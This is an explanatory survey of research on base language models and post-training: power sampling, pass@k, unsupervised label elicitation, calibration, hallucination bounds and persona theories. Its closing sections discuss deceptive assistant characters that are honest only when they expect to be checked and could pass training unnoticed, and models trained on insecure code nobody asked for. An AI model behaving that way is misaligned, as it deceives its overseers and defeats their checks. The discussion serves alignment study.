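In the example, if α is 2 and the program rewrites the whole draft by ordinary sampling each time, the fraction reduces to p(x′)/p(x). When the draft begins with A, the program switches to B whenever it proposes B, which happens in 40% of rounds. When the draft begins with B, the program proposes a version with A in 60% of rounds but accepts only 0.06/0.4, or 15%, of these, so it switches to A in 9% of rounds. In the long run, 0.40/(0.40 + 0.09), or 82%, of the drafts begin with B, as the table shows.

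Karan and Du set α to 4 and worked in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewrites after each new block. They compared the method with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions likelier. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and advanced science questions (GPQA):

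| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Without any training or outside information about the answers, a base model came close to its trained version in mathematics and beat it at programming. But more than half of the gain on the first two tests came from low temperature alone. The lead in programming was ten of 164 problems, and the trained version's reinforcement learning had used only mathematics. The largest improvement that Karan and Du report, 51.9 points on HumanEval, came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which isn't a base model. Power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a different algorithm that reaches similar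 accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

The method may even depend on not fully reaching its target distribution, because the most likely text can be an empty one. In the earlier example, the model had a probability of 0.001 of stopping at once and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of writing a particular answer. If every answer were about that likely, then with α at 4 the empty text would have a weight of 10⁻¹² and all the answers together only about 10⁻²⁹, so a perfect sampler would almost never write anything. But a program that starts from a normal draft and makes ten rewrites per block is unlikely to reach the empty text.

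A later test was less favourable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used newer base models and a longer limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, power sampling beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but the models trained with reinforcement learning were still about ten points ahead. On AIME, a harder school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, it gave no consistent gain:

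| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.6 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Power sampling | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Power sampling also raised the share of AIME answers that ended in a loop from 6.7% to 13.1%. Once text starts repeating, further repetition has a high probability, so a method that favours likely texts will also favour loops. Sharpening therefore seems to help when the model's most likely long solutions are good, which is often not the case on hard problems.

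### Success within k attempts

If an ability is present but improbable, more attempts should reveal it. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, the chance is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a base model can solve 80% of a set of problems, each in one attempt out of ten, and never solves the others. A trained model can solve only 60% of the problems, but succeeds on each of these in four attempts out of five. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 48% of the set on average and the base model solves 8%. With 14 or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more on average, because more of the problems are within its ability.

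Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In mathematics, they compared Llama and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. One trained model started nearly 30 points ahead, but its base model eventually passed it.

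The base models got no solved examples and often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, so the comparison wasn't set up in their favour. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' solutions were already fairly likely under the base models. They conclude that reinforcement learning made solutions more reliable without adding new ways to reason.

One objection is that the base models may have solved some problems by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once. Luck also favours base models because their answers vary more, so they try more of the possible answers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution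 for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out an unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

The GSM8K check is reassuring, but the AIME check covers too few problems to settle much. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where guessing is much less likely to succeed because a program must pass a full set of tests. However, that comparison was between trained models and versions that had already had some post-training, so the result isn't about base models.

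The training may also have been too short or too narrow for new methods to appear. But in the runs that Yue and colleagues followed, more training raised the score with one attempt and lowered it with 256 attempts, the opposite of what we would expect if this were the problem. They suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration or tasks with many steps might still produce new abilities.

Reinforcement learning may struggle with problems the base model almost never solves, because it can only reward successes the model produces. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving a problem and makes 16 attempts per round, it will succeed in about one round in 6,000 and learn nothing from that problem in the others. Training on easier problems first might help by gradually making success on hard ones more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in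 LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

Base models don't catch up with their trained versions quickly, either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 82.9% of MATH-500 problems within 16 attempts, compared with 94.7% for the trained version. An ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise the right answer. Picking out that attempt takes about ten bits of selection, equivalent to choosing one of four continuations five times.

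### A few decisive tokens

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where the trained model's advantage arose. They ran the base and trained models side by side on 120 AIME problems. When the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone.

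As with URIAL's token comparison, the small percentage of borrowed tokens can be misleading. For example, those tokens made the answers almost twice as long. But the base model wrote the other 96% of the text itself, so it must have been able to carry out most of the steps once guided.

The trained model usually began with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's score. People would be unlikely to think of this prompt without seeing the trained model's answers. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't produce the rest of the gain. Using the base model's own most likely token at the places where the models differed gave only 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain came from the trained model's tokens at those places.

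Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) find in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the distribution used in power sampling differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain. Their program therefore concentrates its rewriting at those points.

### Letting the model find its own labels

The experiments with random labels suggested that a base model might need less human help than few-shot prompts normally give it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took this further with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM gives the base model a set of unlabelled cases, such as claims that may be true or false, and searches for labels that fit together. The researchers then train the model on those labels.

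A set of labels D scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\})$$

Here x_i is a claim, y_i is its label, and the other labelled claims serve as a few-shot prompt. Calling every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict, so the program subtracts a penalty I(D), which counts contradictions:

$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

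The rules for contradictions are simple. For instance, two different answers to a question can't both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A.

Suppose one claim says that tortoises live for about 100 years and another says about five. If the prompt begins with correctly labelled claims about other subjects, the model should assign a high probability to "true" for the first tortoise claim and "false" for the second. Swapping these two labels would also avoid a contradiction, but the swapped labels would fit the other labelled claims less well.

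The search starts with eight random labels. It then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a claim, which may or may not have a label already.
2. It gives the claim the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, it accepts with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

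T is a temperature for the search, unrelated to the one used in sampling, and it falls as the search goes on. The program accepts a drop of 5 points in the score 61% of the time at a T of 10, and less than 1% of the time at a T of 1, so it can escape from a bad set of labels early on. It has to repair contradictions directly because the penalty for them is weak. With α at 50, its usual starting value, a contradictory pair lowers the score no more than a drop of about 4% in the probability of one label does.

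Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tests. The task was always to judge answers, not to write them. The last three columns show the accuracy after training on each kind of label:

| Task | Prompt without examples | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels | ICM's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the solution correct? (GSM8K) | 48% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
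| Is the claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 81.9% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is better? (Alpaca) | 50% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The reference labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA are the benchmarks' own or are derived from their solutions. The Alpaca labels are easier to beat because each is one paid annotator's judgement, while the test counts the majority view of four people as correct. The prompt without examples was Anthropic's long assistant prompt, and even with that much help the models did little better than guessing.

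The method also correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. One would expect this kind of ability from training that rewards guessing who wrote a text.

To test whether Llama can simply tolerate some wrong labels, Wen and colleagues trained it on label sets with the same accuracy as ICM's but with the mistakes placed at random. These always gave worse results than ICM's labels. Starting ICM from eight wrong labels reduced performance only moderately.

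ICM failed at a task designed to be impossible for it. The correct answer was whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with mentioning the sun. The method can find only concepts that are already natural to the model, and it cannot check that they are the ones the user wanted. If "what most people believe" were a more natural meaning of "true" to a model than actual truth, ICM would presumably label common misconceptions as true.

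High-quality human labels sometimes did better than ICM's. Wen and colleagues built two assistants from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, one using ICM's judgements as its reward and one using Anthropic's professional human labels. A reward model from Anthropic gave them similar average scores, but the ICM version was worse at mathematics and code. With 5,000 examples, the reward model trained on human labels was also more accurate on average.

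The tests are public, so Llama may have seen the answers in pretraining. Wen and colleagues find this less worrying because the model did badly with an ordinary prompt, which is weak evidence because such a prompt can miss memorised answers as easily as any other knowledge. Their private data for Claude is better evidence. They also cite work in which Qwen models improved on benchmarks even with random rewards, apparently because test problems had leaked into the models' training data. Karan and Du, Yue and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all relied mainly on Qwen models, so some of the hidden ability they found could be memorised answers.

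### Does post-training add ability?

Several results suggest that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, far too little to store knowledge of a new subject. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of the gap.

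*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, cites a finding that language models have trouble learning ciphers that are rare in pretraining data. But it also cites Donoway and colleagues (2025), who found that small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch when trained on them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah think that how much of post-training is elicitation is still poorly understood.

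The two cases are hard to tell apart from test scores. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a hidden ability and a missing one can give the same score before training, and both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs as it learns:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

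The first term is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and the second is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose a model starts by guessing between two labels, at a loss of 1 bit each, and ends at 0.1 bits. If the loss stays at 1 bit for 20 examples and then drops to 0.1, the model has absorbed about 18 bits, which suggests that it only needed to learn which task to do. If the loss falls steadily over 10,000 examples, the total is about 4,500 bits, which looks more like learning something new. Random labels give a total near zero, because they contain nothing to learn. But the measure depends on the training method, and the paper tests its reasoning on toy models.

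Chess is a good test case because pretraining seems to leave language models weak at it. According to *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), attempts to improve puzzle-solving by reinforcement learning had brought no meaningful gain. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on moves and explanations derived from specialised chess systems raised its score to 48.1%, better than most commercial models. This fits what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, where training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

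*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on examples and training with rewards can each either add ability or only draw out what the model already has. Examples teach nothing new if the model could already have produced them, and rewards may lead to new behaviour if the training lets the model move far enough from its base. The difference seems to depend on whether the training brings in solutions that the base model had almost no chance of writing. There is currently much better evidence that examples from a stronger system do this than that rewards alone do.

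A new ability may also be narrower than it looks. In *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a 25-million-parameter model with no use outside chess puzzles beat recent chess-trained language models on a large set of beginners' puzzles. It apparently succeeded by matching patterns, so a high puzzle score doesn't show that a model has learned to play chess well. But if no prompt could get the base model to match those patterns, training has still added something.

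## How faithfully does a base model reproduce the variety of human writing and behaviour?

A base model's samples usually vary more than its chat version's, and its probabilities tend to match real frequencies better. The base model also predicts people's responses slightly better. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose 30% of people choose 7 when a researcher asks them for a number from 0 to 10. A program that picks all eleven numbers equally often has as much variety as possible but doesn't resemble these people, and one that always answers 7 matches their most common choice but has no variety. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, so that things it gives a 30% probability are true about 30% of the time. This is possible with very little knowledge. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces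 a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated.

### Numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct, and the other three came from an open recipe called Tulu 3. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers.

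The base models chose fairly evenly. The post-trained models all favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models' most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training may have exaggerated an existing preference.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the post-trained ones rarely repeated a number. In ten truly random draws from eleven numbers, about three are repeats on average, and the chance of no repeats at all is only about 1 in 650:

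$$\frac{11!}{11^{10}} \approx 0.0015$$

Three repeats was the most common result for the base models, as it is for a real random number generator, while every post-trained model most often produced none. West and Potts point out that people also tend to pick 7 and avoid repeats. The post-trained models therefore behaved more like people in this test than the base models did, even though the base models were closer to true randomness.

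West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors and hide and seek. The opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and always played against its most likely move. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter models, as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
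| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3, example answers only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Against this opponent, a player whose most likely move has a probability of 0.5 loses half the time, while a random player loses a third of the time. The base model's most likely move usually had a probability of about 0.5, and the model lost 49.4% of its rounds. All the post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which is another common human habit.

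People compared four-line poems by the base model and two post-trained ones. Each model wrote five poems on each of four subjects. The base model wrote the most original poem on every subject, which would happen by chance once in 81 attempts if the three models were equally original. But it never wrote the most pleasant poem, and people preferred one of its poems on only one subject. Its winning poem about coffee mentions adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the post-trained models wrote about rich aromas and the morning.

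### How much of the variety is noise?

A model can also look varied because its outputs go wrong in different ways. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten replies to each of a set of open-ended requests and grouped those with the same meaning. Llama-3-8B's base model produced 8.13 groups on average and its chat version 2.58. But a separate reward model scored the quality of the base model's replies at 1.28 and the chat version's at 7.62, so many of the base model's replies must have been poor.

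If a base model gives eight different replies and only two are usable, the user gets two ideas. A chat model that gives three different usable replies is more useful, although its replies are less diverse.

Wang and colleagues' main experiment suggests that the variety isn't all noise. They had the two models write text together, with a program choosing which model wrote each token. One rule uses the base model where its most likely token has a low probability, because many continuations may be reasonable there. The best rule did 21.3% better on a combined measure of diversity and quality than the strongest existing method that needed no further training. If the base model had added only noise, mixing in its tokens should mostly have lowered the quality.

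How variety is measured also matters. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions with both the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B. The base model's answers formed 9.26 clusters per question on average, and the chat version's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single cluster for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the chat version.

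Liu put two answers in the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of neighbouring characters. If A and B are the sets of pairs in two answers, their similarity is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

and the program merges answers with a similarity of at least 0.4. "About 100 years" and "Roughly a century" share only one of their 29 different pairs, so they count as different answers with a similarity of 0.03. "About 100 years" and "About 200 years" share 12 of 16, which gives 0.75, and they count as the same. The comparison therefore measures variety of wording as much as variety of meaning.

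The gap between the base and chat models also depends on answer length. Liu's main test cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a smaller test with 50 questions, the chat model averaged 3.02 clusters at that length but 8.30 when it could write 200 tokens. Much of the original gap may therefore come from short answers in a uniform style. But for 8% of the questions, all ten longer answers fell into one cluster, and Liu reports that this hardly ever happened with the base model.

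The loss of variety also differs between training recipes. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 9.46 clusters and its full Tulu 3 version averaged 9.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in West and Potts's hide-and-seek game, the Tulu 3 recipe at the same size scored −55.2, compared with 33.8 for the base model. A model can apparently vary its wording a great deal and still make predictable choices.

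To judge whether a base model's variety is human, one has to compare its answers with people's answers to the same question. More clusters aren't necessarily better or more human. Ten people asked for the capital of France should all give the same answer, so a base model that gives several has too much variety.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting a model's answers into groups by confidence. For each group they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

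$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of questions at each confidence level. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and 40 questions with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The first group has a gap of 15 points and the second has none, so the error is 9 points.

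The best-known early example of post-training's effect on calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, and post-training made them less so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this report and describes the pattern as general, even where post-training raises accuracy.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar result when it compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format added another 2.7 points of error.

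A model that is calibrated when it picks a multiple-choice letter may not be calibrated when it answers freely, since it can word the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled many answers to each question and used another model to group them by meaning. They measured a model's confidence as the share of its answers in the largest group. If seven answers in ten mean "Paris", its confidence in Paris is 70%.

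In tests of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Post-trained models weren't reliably calibrated in any of these styles.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Treating all other answers as one, its average penalty is

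$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If it lowered the 70% to 60%, the penalty would fall to about 0.673. Pretraining favours any change that lowers the penalty, so the model will probably learn a simple correction like this one.

To make the correction, though, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, so it needs to estimate how likely it is to end up with "Paris" before it begins the sentence. With step-by-step reasoning, the answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet, which may explain why calibration fails there. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when it has no correction of this kind left to make. The claim that pretraining finds all the easy corrections is an assumption, supported by the experiments and by weaker proofs.

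Base models' calibration may also be less sensitive to a question's wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's base model was already well calibrated when given a single wording of a question, so using several paraphrases hardly improved its calibration. The chat version's answers varied more between paraphrases.

In a calibrated model, variety is useful because disagreement between samples indicates uncertainty. Post-training can remove this signal. On 40% of TruthfulQA's questions, all ten answers from the chat model in Liu's main test fell into one cluster, whether they were right or wrong. On those questions, measuring disagreement was no better than chance at finding the wrong answers.

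### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

If a calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 40%, that answer will be wrong 60% of the time when it is sampled. The text may still show no doubt. Biographies normally give a date of birth without hedging, so a model that continues a biography will do the same even if its probabilities are spread over the whole year.

Suppose a base model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Across many such people, the dates it states will be right one time in 365, which matches the probability it gave them. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though it states a false birthday 99.7% of the time.

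Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a lower bound on how often a calibrated model states falsehoods. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. In the restatement in *Innovation* (2026), the rate of falsehoods is roughly the missing mass, given certain assumptions about how facts are distributed. The missing mass is the probability that a new document contains a fact absent from the training data.

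We can use the facts that occur only once in a collection to estimate how often new mentions will be of facts it lacks. If 200 of 1,000 mentions of birthdays in a collection are of birthdays that occur nowhere else in it, then about 20% of new mentions will probably be of birthdays that the collection lacks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) correspondingly predicts that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

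They also prove a more general result by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the texts are valid and half are random errors, and the task is to tell which is which. Any language model can take this test if one counts a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of errors when writing is then at least

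$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judging}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the texts it counts as valid and their real probability.

For the unknown birthday, there is one valid date and 364 errors. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it judges every date invalid. It is wrong about the valid half of the test, so its judging error is 0.5. The value of δ is zero because no text passes the threshold. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the true rate.

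A model could avoid all such errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would predict text badly, because people seldom write that in the middle of a biography. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contains no errors. Real training data contains many misconceptions, so real error rates should be higher.

Post-training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but according to Kalai and colleagues it often doesn't, because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, three times for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates.

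### Predicting people in experiments

Binz and colleagues collected transcripts of psychology experiments, containing nearly 26 million responses, that allow a direct comparison with people. In one experiment, people press one key if a compound such as "seaplane" is a real English word and another if it isn't. The researchers give the model the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, then record −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the key the person pressed next. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557 per response, or a typical probability of about 21%.

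Binz and colleagues express the effect of post-training in standard deviations, calculated for each experiment and then averaged. Instruction tuning made predictions worse by 0.11, training for reasoning by 0.14, and training for images by 0.07. If the scores were normally distributed, a difference of 0.11 would mean that a response picked at random from the base model's results was better predicted than one picked at random from the chat model's results only about 53% of the time.

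However, the gap is growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over these generations.

Part of the loss could come from overconfidence. If 70% of people choose A and a model gives A a probability of 95%, its average penalty is 0.93, compared with 0.61 for a model that gives it 70%. Both models rank A first, so both would predict 70% of the choices correctly. But Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also predicted fewer choices correctly, so overconfidence can't be the only cause. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that training a model to reason correctly may overwrite the human biases it had learned.

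Personal details about participants hardly improved predictions of their responses. Binz and colleagues began each transcript with an interview that gave facts such as the participant's age, gender, nationality and education. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations for both base and instruction-tuned models. One possible reason is that the participant's earlier responses were already in the prompt and were more informative than the interview. The result is compatible with the success of life-story prompts in surveys, because those tests were of groups rather than individuals.

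This test is also easier than simulating a person. The model is given each of the participant's actual responses before it predicts the next, so its mistakes can't build up as they would if it wrote the whole session itself. Post-training doesn't have to cause the loss. Centaur, a model trained further on part of the same collection, predicted people's behaviour on new tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than before that training.

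### Working out who wrote a text

To predict a text well, a model should use any clues about its author. Users of base models sometimes call the ability to do this "truesight", especially when a model names the writer of an unsigned text.

Small amounts of evidence about who wrote a text add up quickly. If each word carried 0.1 bits of evidence for the right author (an invented figure), 150 words would carry 15 bits, enough to single out one of about 33,000 equally likely writers. The practical limit may be much lower, because real clues overlap and a model can only name writers whose work it has seen enough of.

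Most of the controlled evidence in this area concerns simpler questions than who wrote a text. Wen and colleagues' method was better than people at judging which of two blog posts a man wrote, and Laubrock's tests involved judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Both results suggest that base models learn a good deal about authors, but neither test required a model to name one.

Reports of models identifying people from their writing are mostly anecdotes, and many of the recent ones concern chat models. *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a bibliography on Branwen's website with entries up to 2026, lists reports from several people that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised them. The journalist Kelsey Piper says in the title of her report that the model needed 150 words of text. The bibliography also includes formal studies, such as 2023 work by Staab and colleagues on inferring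 private information from text.

Anecdotes can't show how often a model recognises writers from their text. If 1,000 writers try this and the model recognises 30, the reports will mostly come from those 30. The model may also have seen the text in training, or recognised its subject rather than its style. A fair test would give the base and chat versions of the same model new texts on unfamiliar subjects by a fixed list of writers. Even then, a base model might use clues about the author to continue a text well without being able to name them.

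### Where the learned distribution departs from human text

The birthday example also shows how a base model assigns the wrong probabilities to rare text. In a collection large enough to contain every biography, the sentence with the right date would have nearly all the probability. The model gives that sentence a probability of only 1/365 and spreads the rest over 364 false ones.

It is hard to check whether a model gives ordinary sentences the right probabilities, because nobody knows their true values. In 2022, LeBrun and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on text generated by another language model, whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. The new models gave too little probability to sequences from the original model, especially rarer ones, and too much to sequences the researchers had deliberately garbled. More training text reduced these errors but didn't remove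 them. A base model's output can therefore be more varied than human writing and still miss some of the variety in it, because part of what the model produces is text nobody would write. The misplaced probability also contributes to incoherence in long texts.

Even a perfect predictor would reproduce the text it was trained on, which isn't the same as what people think or do. Some people write far more than others. If 90 tortoise owners each publish one post and ten enthusiasts publish 50 each, the enthusiasts wrote 85% of the posts. A model trained on those posts could be perfectly calibrated about the next one and still give a misleading picture of tortoise owners.

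Calibration on factual questions has the same limit. If most pages that answer a question repeat a misconception, the best prediction is that the next page will repeat it too. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument implies calibration about the truth only if the answers people write on such pages are mostly correct.

Developers change the mixture further when they filter web pages, remove duplicates and add more code or mathematics. Since few disclose the final proportions, outsiders often can't tell whether an unusual habit in a base model comes from people, from the choice of documents or from a failure to learn.

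## Does a base model already contain an assistant character?

A base model has learned to predict many kinds of speakers, including helpful professionals, robots in fiction and, if its training data is recent, real chatbots. The assistant character probably draws on all of these. Researchers have found parts of it in base models, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they have not found a complete character that appears whenever the prompt doesn't specify who is speaking. In recent models, it is hard to tell which parts come from human writing and which from earlier chatbots.

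### Many characters and no fixed one

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, janus proposed thinking of models like GPT-3 as simulators. Earlier writers on AI safety had debated three kinds of AI: agents, which pursue a goal on their own; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which answer questions. According to *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that GPT is none of these.

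A base model can write the part of many different characters. Given the opening of a story about a robot determined to stop global warming, it predicts what the robot does next. Given half an interview with a climate scientist, it predicts the next answer. It can also continue a table of temperatures, which has no character with goals. The robot's determination is part of the story and is weak evidence about the model, just as a murder in a novel is weak evidence about the novelist.

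In the mixture formula, the persona is part of the source, and a text may need several personas at once. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt says that Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but that there is something about him she doesn't know. In the model's continuation, David has been pursuing the same job for months and gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this requires modelling what each character knows and wants, as well as modelling the story's author.

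Anthropic's essay credits this picture to earlier work, including that of Andreas and janus in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. The picture, like the mixture formula, concerns only what a base model predicts. It leaves open what happens when developers train the model to speak as one character nearly all the time.

### A character with very little in it

In 2021, Askell and colleagues wrote 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. At the time, their base models' training data could have contained very little about assistants of that kind. The conversations don't show what the assistant thinks about being switched off, or how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking. If a user asks about either, the model still has to predict an answer.

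nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that the assistant character started out highly underspecified, and that models filled it in partly from what people say about language models. *Alignment Fine Tuning is Character Writing* describes a similar difficulty with an invented character. A short description wasn't enough for the model to play her well, but with the whole text of a story about her in the prompt, it answered convincingly even on subjects far from the story. The essay warns that a base model given a vague persona falls back on "crude stereotypes". This is one writer's experience, but it is what the mixture formula would predict, because a vague description fits many characters and the commonest ones get most of the weight.

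Post-training supplies far more detail than a prompt can, but it can't settle everything. Suppose that two possible characters, c₁ and c₂, would give every answer in the training data D with the same probability. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(c_1 \mid D)}{p(c_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(c_1)}{p(c_2)} \cdot \frac{p(D \mid c_1)}{p(D \mid c_2)} = \frac{p(c_1)}{p(c_2)}$$

The training does not change the relative weights of c₁ and c₂. If c₁ is honest by nature and c₂ is honest only because it expects to be checked, they behave differently only in situations that the training never covered, and pretraining determines which is more likely. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay argues informally that many characters, some of them deceptive, would produce no bad outputs during training, and that what people have written about misbehaving AI may affect which of them the model ends up with.

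### Post-training as evidence about the Assistant

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model, which turns this into a general account of chat models. On this account, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, including various possibilities for what the Assistant is like. Each later training example is evidence about the Assistant, much as text added to a prompt is evidence about its source, and it increases the weight on characters that would have given the trained answer.

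Suppose that the training examples contain code with security holes that nobody asked for. With invented numbers, one such example would change the weights like this:

| Character | Weight before | Probability of insecure code, unasked | Weight after | Probability if the user asks for it | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
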